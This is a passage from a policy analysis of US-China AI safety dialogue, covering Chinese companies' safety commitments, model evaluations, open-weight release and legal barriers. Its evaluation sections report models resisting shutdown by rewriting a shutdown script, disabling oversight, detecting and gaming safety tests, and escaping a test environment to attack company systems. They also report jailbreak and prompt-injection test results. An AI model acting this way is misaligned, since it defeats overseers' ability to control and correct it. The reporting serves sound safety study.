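Outsiders offer three main explanations for China's interest in the talks: its leaders are worried about AI, they want relief from chip controls, or they want the status of setting rules alongside the United States. These motives can coexist, but each leads to different expectations for the talks.

China would apparently welcome looser chip controls from the talks, but they don't appear to be its reason for holding them. If chips were the main aim, Beijing should make relief a condition of talking and accept useful chips when Washington offers them, and it has done neither consistently. Chinese officials have repeatedly asked for looser controls, but China agreed to the dialogue in May without a general relaxation and then held up the licensed H200 chips, though it may have been waiting for better chips on better terms. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen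 even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen even though disputes over chips were still unresolved.

If Chinese concern about AI safety is genuine, it should show up in domestic policy, where there is no American audience and precautions have drawbacks, and there is some evidence that it does. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) says a new Chinese safety framework warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend". Lee adds that the framework recognizes loss of control and AI-assisted biological threats. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes policymakers preparing for some of the same dangers that worry Anthropic's researchers. The plan to make companies keep their most capable models closed is better evidence than any of these documents, because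 open models have won Chinese companies users around the world. However, closed models are also easier to censor, which could be another reason for the plan.

Some prominent Chinese scientists are worried about AI. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Both statements appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence and was looking for hopeful signs. Zeng also told a commentator from the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that safety should be the top priority (Jin, 2026, *Superintelligence development*).

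Lee finds that such people have much less institutional power than the security and industrial agencies. The government wants the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research institute, argued that the Party-state already sees general AI, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, as attainable and necessary. Chinese concern about safety may nonetheless be genuine, because a government can fear an accident and still want the technology quickly, as Washington does. China is therefore unlikely to offer to slow down, but its interest in monitoring and emergency plans is quite believable.

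A government seeking standing should favour large stages and general principles over technical detail. WAICO and the foreign ministry's talk of two major powers fit this well. So does a proposal by the scholar Di Dongsheng, who urged Beijing in *China's AI Strategy* to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, at a loss if necessary. He does not speak for the government. The explanation fits the New York session less well, because state media gave that meeting one line. It also does not easily account for the Yuyuan Tantian list, because reporting deadlines and consequences for a side that stays silent would bring China little prestige and could embarrass it.

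Concern about AI's dangers and a desire for international standing both explain more of China's behavior than a desire for chips does. Most of what China has done so far, such as founding an organization and calling for human control, was easy to do and would serve either motive. Its use of the incident channel will be better evidence of which one matters more. If a Chinese company lost control of a model, telling Washington promptly would win Beijing no chips and would damage its reputation, at least for a while, so the government would have little reason to do it unless it took the danger seriously.

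## How seriously Chinese AI companies treat severe risks

If a Chinese company lost control of a model, its engineers would probably find out first, and Beijing could tell Washington only what the company had noticed and reported. The companies also do much of the testing whose results the two governments might want to compare. Talks about AI safety will therefore achieve more if Chinese developers look for severe risks in their models and act on what they find.

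### The promises of 2024

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories promised to decide in advance which dangerous abilities would be unacceptable in a model, and what they would do if a model came close to having them. Zhipu, a Beijing company now known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). The organizers had approached other Chinese companies, and Singer does not assume that those that didn't sign were uninterested.

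Seven months later, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic pledge called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry, led the effort, and the ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), announced the commitments. Some of the wording is identical to the Seoul text. The companies promised to red-team their models for severe threats, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures responsible for security.

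The most important difference here is that the Seoul text centres on red lines, while the Chinese text has more on data security, critical infrastructure and open-source releases. A company could keep the Chinese promises without stating what would make it hold back a model. Singer suggests that Beijing wanted AI to help the economy and did not want to appear to be restricting it. However, the ministry's backing gives the Chinese promises more force than a voluntary pledge usually has. Recommendations from the alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 later became the foundation for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

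### Whether the companies kept them

In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance was "patchy" worldwide. They also reported that CnAISDA, a network of Chinese AI institutions, had restated the alliance's promises in July 2025, but that DeepSeek was missing from this second round.

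An unsigned reader comment under the article calls it "highly misleading". The commenter says the supposed second round was only the alliance's plan for future work, so companies would not have signed it yet. The commenter also says that DeepSeek and other major companies disclosed that same month how they had carried out the original promises, and links to a CAICT website.

The commenter makes a good point that DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence if the document was a list of future tasks. But the disclosures concern the alliance's promises, while the charge of non-compliance concerns the promises made in Seoul, so both sides could be right. The disclosures are also self-reported and published on a website run by the think tank that announced the pledge.

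A count by the American research firm SemiAnalysis is a rough measure of the companies' openness about safety. The firm looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and the developers had published the results by launch for only nine, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

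These numbers look bad for companies that promised transparency, but they do not measure compliance. The count starts years before the promises, it presumably includes many minor models, and the companies may have run tests they did not publish. It also gives no equivalent figure for American companies.

Z.ai had not published a safety framework by June 2026, two years after it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. DeepSeek did not sign the commitments, but on 3 December 2026 it published a policy on severe risks that comes much closer to what they require.

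### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The finding about Z.ai comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a questionnaire, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded each company in each area. One of them was Zeng Yi, the Chinese scientist who warned the UN Security Council about extinction. The institute averaged the grades on the American scale, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F.

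| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
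| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The three Chinese companies scored well below the three leaders, but all three scored higher than Mistral and two scored higher than xAI, so nationality alone does not explain the results. All three failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and checks by outsiders. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, which include how models perform on standard safety benchmarks.

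The grades depend heavily on what a company publishes or is willing to tell the institute. Z.ai answered the questionnaire, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. A company that tests carefully but keeps the results private gets much the same grade as one that does not test. Some indicators also measure whether a company joined Western initiatives, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The experts chose their own weights, so the gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba is not meaningful, but the gap of almost 1.8 between Anthropic and Z.ai is too large to dismiss for that reason.

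The institute writes that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety. It describes leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity". This is a fair criticism of a company that may build something its regulators do not understand. Such passivity is less worrying for diplomacy, because a company that waits for instructions may well follow rules that Beijing and Washington agree on. The leading American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have themselves all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line.

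Changes inside companies are hard to judge from outside. In August 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety. But TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) lists almost only data work for the department, such as finding data, cleaning it and checking its quality.

### Tests for extreme risks inside China

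The most developed Chinese system for judging severe risks comes from outside the companies. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets two thresholds for each danger. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, its developer should suspend development, release or both.

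The laboratory applied these thresholds to the 18 models it tested that summer. The tests covered help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, as well as manipulation, deception, self-replication, collusion between models and AI research without human control. Some models crossed yellow lines, but none crossed a red one. Elmgren and colleagues note that the laboratory used Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's testing software, which should help the two countries' testers understand each other's results. They still considered Chinese safety work far less mature than American work.

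The laboratory has since gained influence over standards. In March 2026 its director, Zhou Bowen, became chair of a new working group on AI safety at TC260, China's main standards body in this field, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. At the group's first meeting he suggested that countries explore recognizing each other's test results.

CAICT also tests models. In July 2025 it tested the security of 15 code-writing models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated two as high risk and nine as medium risk, as Jeffrey Ding describes in *ChinAI #351*. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. It usually publishes results without naming the companies, so outsiders cannot tell which of them has a problem.

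Concordia AI gives models from both countries a Risk Index, on which a higher number means more danger. *10 key insights*, from an early round, reports that the highest score so far had risen over a year by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. These figures reflect only the riskiest model, so the average score may have changed much less. Scores for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families stayed low, while those for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax spiked early and then fell in some areas.

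Later rounds were less reassuring. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety on loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of its platform in July, so new tests may explain some of the increase.

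Also in July, Concordia published its 2026 report *State of AI Safety in China*. The rapid growth it found in Chinese frontier safety research, mentioned earlier, is encouraging, but a university paper about deceptive models doesn't necessarily change what companies do before a release.

### American and British tests

The US government's tests of Chinese models began with DeepSeek. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In one test its staff made openly malicious requests using a common trick for getting around safeguards. The 94 percent figure that Singer and Knight cite is the result for DeepSeek's most secure model in this test. In another test, CAISI's staff planted instructions meant to divert an AI agent from its task, and agents built on DeepSeek's model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the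 American models. MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds* noted that CAISI also reported censorship in the models' answers.

Those models are long out of date. Two months later, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at its release but trailed the leading American models.

More recent results are mixed. CAISI's assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 found that the model would help develop exploits, which are working ways to break into software through its flaws. It also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models. But it appeared to resist hijacking and attempts to bypass its safeguards better than other Chinese open-weight models, which suggests Z.ai had worked on the weakness CAISI found in DeepSeek.

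Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). CAISI and the British AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 together. CAISI reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In one attempt, it completed a simulated attack on a network.

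K3 was nonetheless well behind the best models. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 scored 32 percent on one exploit benchmark, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. On 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the usual goal of such an attack. The strongest comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so these results compare what the models can do. A paying customer would also have had to get past those safeguards.

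Test scores are becoming harder to interpret in both countries because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never detecting tests to nearly matching American models in a few months. A model that behaves well because it detects signs of a test may behave differently in ordinary use. This shared problem would be a good subject for a technical exchange.

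### A test that DeepSeek paid for

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Concordia AI published the evaluation in November 2026. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek agreed in advance to a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and did not review, revise or veto the findings. Until then, most of the companies that had paid outsiders for such audits were American.

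范 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* that DeepSeek's model, running without guardrails, rewrote the shutdown script in 40 percent of tests of whether it would resist being turned off. With guardrails on, the rate fell to 12 percent. Attackers who adapted to the model's replies cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. The guardrails restored 18 to 47 of those points.

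Other findings were milder. V4 Pro was less capable than the best models in all five risk areas Concordia tested. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a real online target by itself. It beat the human baseline on some biology tests, so it might help someone with little training fix a failed laboratory procedure. Concordia considered it much safer overall than the April version. Concordia also warned that the model often noticed it was being tested and sometimes took shortcuts, which makes the shutdown figures less certain.

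Another Chinese safety group had reached similar conclusions a month earlier. In its tests, DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). American models have behaved similarly. Singer mentions that OpenAI's o1 tried to deactivate its oversight mechanism in 5 percent of cases in an earlier test, though the two tests are too different to compare percentages.

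DeepSeek paid for these results and let Concordia publish them, which is some of the best evidence that a leading Chinese company takes severe risks seriously. The main reservation is that few organisations in China do this work, and the one DeepSeek paid also helped write the framework from which DeepSeek has since borrowed risk categories. Tests by an organisation without such ties would be a useful check.

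### Why published weights change the problem

The gap between 12 and 40 percent is important because DeepSeek publishes its weights. V4 Pro has guardrails on DeepSeek's website, but they run on the company's servers and don't come with the downloaded model. The download keeps whatever caution DeepSeek trained into the model, but users can train it further until it stops refusing. DeepSeek also cannot see what these users ask or cut off their access.

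FAR.AI, a research group that looks for weaknesses in models, points out in *Security Stress Test* that nobody can patch copies of an open-weight model already in use, so the developer cannot repair a mistake after release either. Once somebody shares a way around the safeguards, it works on those copies indefinitely. The company has full control of the model only until release, so its tests before then matter far more than they would for a model it could withdraw.

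This risk grows as open models improve. The British AI Security Institute estimates that the gap between open and closed models in cyber ability is shrinking, which leaves defenders "a short window to prepare" (reported in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). Clark's company, Anthropic, competes with open models, but the estimate is the institute's.

In its joint report with the Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also objects to open release on economic grounds, calling it a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent and comparing it to the spread of cheap Huawei equipment. The committee warns that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. But it concedes that American businesses choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model competes on both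 price and performance.

Kimi K3's size offers some protection against misuse. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, and a model that large needs many specialized chips to run. Most criminals would have to rent those chips, and the rental company could refuse them. This would not stop a foreign intelligence service, and smaller models, which need fewer chips, keep getting better.

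### The case for openness

Published weights are useful when two rival governments distrust each other, because an American agency can download a Chinese open-weight model and test what it can do without asking the company or negotiating with Beijing. A Chinese agency cannot do this with Anthropic's Mythos, whose weights are not public.

DeepSeek makes a similar argument in its December policy, saying that open release speeds up research, encourages innovation and lets outsiders examine how a model behaves, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A hospital or law firm can run an open model on its own machines without sending private data to anyone. Open models also help defenders, as Hugging Face found when closed American models refused to help it fight off the summer's attack. For developing countries, a free model may be the only affordable way to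 use advanced AI on their own terms. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy asks in *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026) how far open models might count as global public goods.

Beijing has its own reasons to favour open models. They have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may have improved opinions of China, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models*. The article infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider any of them an unacceptable risk. The day after Moonshot released K3, Xi urged his audience in Shanghai to seize a "historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but in the same speech he warned about how fast AI was advancing.

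A company can gain the benefits of openness without publishing everything at once. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of access, in which developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks. Two Chinese legal scholars, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, take a similar position. They think open models do not urgently need regulation yet, but that a jump in ability could change this quickly. They want China to set up a permanent centre to assess the risks and to sort models by how dangerous they would be if misused.

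The case for openness is strong for a model that adds little to what criminals can already do. It is much weaker for one like Mythos, because attackers could use the model the day it came out, while defenders would need months to fix the flaws it found. Delaying full release after a limited one would give defenders some of that time, and researchers would still eventually get an open model.

### New rules for releasing weights

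Some Chinese companies have begun to take precautions against severe risks. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in September 2026, and Moonshot restricted the use of Kimi for cyberattacks, according to Concordia's newsletter. DeepSeek's policy of 3 December is the most detailed example. The company will approve online access and the publication of weights separately. Before publishing any weights, it will test the model, with no guardrails in place, for risks involving cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

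In each area, DeepSeek will compare the new model with the best current open and closed models. If it is weaker than the best open model, DeepSeek can publish it under standard procedures. If it matches or beats the best open model but not the leading closed ones, DeepSeek must check it against red lines and reduce the risks, and an ethics committee must approve the release. If it matches the leading closed models, DeepSeek can publish it only if its analysis shows a sufficient safety margin below the red lines.

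The first of these comparisons has a weakness, because its standard changes when competitors release stronger models. Suppose DeepSeek builds a model that is slightly better at cyberattacks than any open model, so the committee has to approve it. If Moonshot then publishes a stronger one, DeepSeek's model drops into the lowest category even though it is no safer. DeepSeek could reasonably reply that one more dangerous model adds little once the first is public, but if every company followed the same rule, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

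Enforcement is also uncertain. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, product and other teams, and invites outside experts when necessary. It will rely on judgement instead of fixed numbers, and the company has not promised to publish its full analysis for the most capable models. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will always keep their safety promises when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek's next release will give some indication of how the policy is enforced, since each model must now come with a statement of the risks the company evaluated and its reasons for publishing.

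When the Chinese start-up MiniMax introduced its M4 model in December, it restricted some abilities in the public version and offered them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions, reports Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. In the company's own tests, M4 had broken modern encryption schemes with no publicly known weaknesses. It had also escaped from a closed test environment and attacked MiniMax's own systems, after which the company strengthened its defences. The report comes from Chinese state media, and a start-up has some interest in advertising a model as dangerously capable. But MiniMax withheld abilities it could have released, which is more than most companies' promises have required of them. The restriction will protect the public only if users cannot train the missing abilities back into the published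 model, which outside testers can try to do.

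## Ways to engage Chinese companies and researchers directly

Outsiders can test a published model without asking anyone, but to learn how a company tested it before release, or what went wrong along the way, they need people inside the company to talk to them. Such conversations don't require a treaty, and scientists from the two countries already hold them. The companies seldom do, partly because of rules that both governments wrote for other purposes.

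### Meetings between experts

Kimmel writes that Concordia AI counts 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. Most publish little. The Brookings dialogue with Tsinghua, which Fu Ying helped start, brings together former officials, scholars and technical experts. Its participants were discussing AI in nuclear command well before Biden and Xi agreed on the Lima sentence. Those discussions may have helped lead to the agreement, but the public record does not show that they did.

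The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are easier to judge because they issue statements. Senior scientists, including Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, have met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice and, in July 2025, Shanghai, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. At the 2024 Beijing meeting, they proposed red lines against AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, deceiving their creators, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks.

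The Venice statement, later that year, turned to enforcement. Under the text published in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their own governments that a system will not cross such lines, and countries could refuse market access to those that ignored the standards. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also calls for governments to prepare for emergencies and support independent research on verification. Most of the signatories are academics, who cannot commit any company to these measures.

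American companies have sent staff to some unofficial meetings with Chinese experts. The Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed Chinese institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023. In April 2025, researchers from several leading American companies, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences attended a conference in Singapore that produced a shared list of research priorities. The next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), lists among its priorities ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI and secure facilities for testing AI. Such facilities would be particularly useful to rivals, who might let outsiders test a model if nobody could steal it.

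Shanghai's annual World AI Conference is another meeting place. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes it as a hub for workshops and policy dialogues. At the 2026 conference, Concordia AI ran a safety forum where participants including Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab discussed open weights and AI systems that improve themselves.

There is very little public evidence of contact between the safety teams of American and Chinese companies. Commercial contact is more common. People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service began offering Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in October. The same month, a body within the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, announced that it had taken on projects from both OpenAI and Alibaba. Alibaba's project provides isolated environments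 for running AI agents. This kind of isolation failed when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. If engineers from both companies work on Alibaba's project, they will be cooperating on safety.

### From joint statements to policy

Some of this shared work has reached the institutions that advise Beijing. Xiao Qian organized her proposals around three kinds of risk, which her centre, Tsinghua CISS, acknowledges came from the International AI Safety Report, written by researchers from many countries. CICIR's May essay cited the same report, according to AI Safety China. Neither the proposals nor the essay is government policy, but officials who read these scholars will find the same categories that Western researchers use.

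The most likely way to influence company policy is through Concordia AI, which helped write the framework from which DeepSeek took risk categories. The framework's red lines resemble those the scientists proposed in 2024. The scientists may have influenced the framework, but Concordia could also have drawn on risk frameworks that Western companies had published.

Former negotiators expect less from official talks than participants in unofficial (Track 2) talks do. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six participants in Track 2 AI talks to rate twelve topics for a government dialogue. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The sample was small, and most of the thirteen people were Kimmel's own contacts.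 Companies could start repairing open-source software without waiting for a government dialogue.

### What one company could do alone

The simplest step is to publish test methods. Shanghai AI Lab did not need British permission to use the Inspect software, because the British institute had already released it. More Chinese developers could use such methods. Only five of the ten leading ones reported safety results with any release over the past year, according to Concordia figures that Thorbecke cites. Companies should keep some test questions private, because biology questions can be dangerous in themselves and developers can train a model to pass questions they have seen. The procedure and scoring rules are usually safe to release.

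A company can also reach Chinese policy circles without a special channel by publicly disclosing its own accidents. Thorbecke reports that Clement Delangue of Hugging Face has said he sometimes wonders what would have happened if his company had kept quiet about the summer's attack. Chinese writers took up the story within weeks, and Tsinghua CISS used it to argue for keeping the two countries in contact.

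Such accounts would be easier to compare if companies agreed on a format. A short form could cover which model was involved, what it did, which outside systems it reached, whether copies remained and how staff stopped it. Agreeing on the form would be easy, but companies would still have to admit to embarrassing accidents.

Inviting outside testers requires more trust. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to test its models and gave up any veto over the findings. An American company could match this by admitting a tester from a third country, such as Singapore, and sending the report to both governments. Admitting a Chinese tester would be closer to the reciprocity that Cai Cuihong of Fudan wants. But that would be much harder at present, because American companies suspect that Chinese users are copying their models.

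### How nuclear laboratories cooperated

American and Soviet weapons scientists got to know each other during the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. In February 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union broke up, the directors of the American laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore visited Russia's two secret weapons design centres, and the Russian directors visited America. The scientists began with joint physics experiments, and from 1994 they worked on protecting plutonium and highly enriched uranium. American laboratories signed contracts directly with Russian institutes, which installed sensors, seals, better scales and accounting systems to detect missing material. Russia ended most of the work in 2014, after annexing Crimea.

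Several conditions made this possible. Both governments feared that somebody would steal the material, and both owned their laboratories and approved the contacts. Russia was short of money, and the United States paid for much of the equipment. The laboratories could also work together on things like fences and scales without revealing how a warhead works.

Two of these conditions partly hold for AI. Washington and Beijing both worry about criminals with dangerous models, and engineers could discuss how to contain an agent during a test without revealing how they trained it. But the AI companies are private competitors, and Chinese companies do not need American money. In October 2026, DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

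A smaller programme between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories is the closer precedent. It began in the mid-1990s and led to a joint demonstration in Beijing in July 1998 of ways to protect nuclear material. It collapsed soon afterwards, when American politicians accused China of stealing warhead designs. The scientists had been working on locks and on accounting for nuclear material, but the accusations made any contact between the laboratories look suspect.

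### American restrictions

The US Commerce Department added Z.ai to the Entity List in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of AI two months later, saying that both helped China's military to modernize. Anyone sending them goods, software or technical information that fall under US export law needs a licence, and officials usually reject applications. The list does not forbid meeting their staff, discussing published research or using their products, so Amazon can sell access to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model. An American engineer should get legal advice before emailing Z.ai an unpublished test for the model, because doing so might require a licence.

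Many organizations avoid contact that the law allows. In 2019 the IEEE, an international engineering association, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers after the US added the company to its Entity List, then reversed the decision within days when the Commerce Department clarified the rules. Americans could still attend a meeting at the Beijing Academy of AI, which co-hosted the 2024 meeting that produced the red lines, but a cautious employer might tell them not to. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Alvin Wang Graylin writes that the main grievance he found in China's AI industry was export controls and the Entity List, rather than tariffs.

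Chinese researchers also have little lawful access to the best American models. OpenAI blocked access to its programming interface from China in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they are based. In June, the US government went further and barred foreign use of Anthropic's strongest models. It soon lifted the order for Fable 5, but Lawfare, an American legal publication, argues that the lost trust will be hard to repair. Chinese scientists may therefore have no permitted way to check an American company's safety results.

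US government restrictions on DeepSeek mostly affect the agencies themselves. Lawfare notes that the December 2025 defence bill ordered the Pentagon to remove the company's models within 30 days. People's Daily Online reports that in October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products and stop buying them. Private companies can still use the models and talk to DeepSeek. Government testers such as CAISI would presumably need an exemption or separate computers to keep examining the models.

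Competition law matters most when companies want to act together, because American law prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Two companies that share methods for detecting a deceptive model, or warn each other about a flaw, run little legal risk if they don't discuss prices or release plans. The law is a serious obstacle if they want to slow development together. An agreement to delay their next models by six months, for example, would restrict what customers could buy, and a worthy motive might not protect the companies in court.

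### Chinese restrictions

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to stop the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. The draft covers restricted models that companies deploy abroad, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt. While the government prepares the final rules, companies must register before exporting the listed technologies.

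The form of access would matter a lot for safety work. An American tester could probably question an unreleased Chinese model through a programming interface while the model stayed on servers in China. If the developer sent a copy of the weights, it might need to register the transfer or get a licence. According to a post by Yuyuan Tantian that ChinaTechNews describes, a ban would apply to models trained on what China calls "core data", and restrictions would apply to those trained on "important data". The post also said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained the right to release open models and license them overseas, so the system does not look like a general ban on open models.

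Individual employees may have more to fear from rules about leaks. The risk analysis firm RANE (2026) reported in July that Chinese officials had discussed treating the theft or leak of proprietary model technology as an offence under the National Security Law. An engineer would then have to be sure that a conversation about a failed safety test revealed nothing proprietary.

Travel is also difficult. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and other reports said that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. China has not published such a rule, so it is hard to know how many people it affects. Meeting in Shanghai or Singapore avoids some of the problem, but employees without passports cannot travel to Singapore.

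### The distillation dispute

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Rowe, 2026, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*). In June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest such campaign it had seen. In July, after the release of Kimi K3, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). The official advisory of 8 September named six Chinese companies, and Anthropic separately blamed seven laboratories (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*). At the end of September, OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top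 Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The February figures average roughly 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could produce that many, so the case depends on how the accounts behaved together and who controlled them, which only Anthropic can see in full. Its records could show that somebody collected answers on a large scale, but not how much of a Chinese model's ability came from those answers. EconoTimes notes that the public disclosures do not measure this for the industry either.

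Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that independent researchers criticized the claims for lacking evidence. Dean Ball, a senior official at OpenAI, also doubted that distillation could explain the model's performance, according to Lawfare. His view carries some weight because his employer had an interest in saying the opposite. Moonshot may have copied on a large scale and still built most of K3's ability itself.

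The Chinese government has answered more forcefully than the companies. Alibaba had not replied to Global Times when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported the June accusation. China's commerce ministry said, in a statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the charges "lack any actual evidence" and ignore how soon Chinese models followed American ones. The timing partly supports the ministry if the charge concerns Fable 5, because Moonshot released K3 only five weeks after Washington cut off foreign access, but Moonshot could have used older Claude models. In September the ministry promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

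Beijing also accuses American companies of training on Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). People's Daily Online cites a Bloomberg report that Meta used Alibaba's Qwen while training its own system. The technique may be the same, but Alibaba publishes Qwen for others to use, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid copying and it says the accounts were fake.

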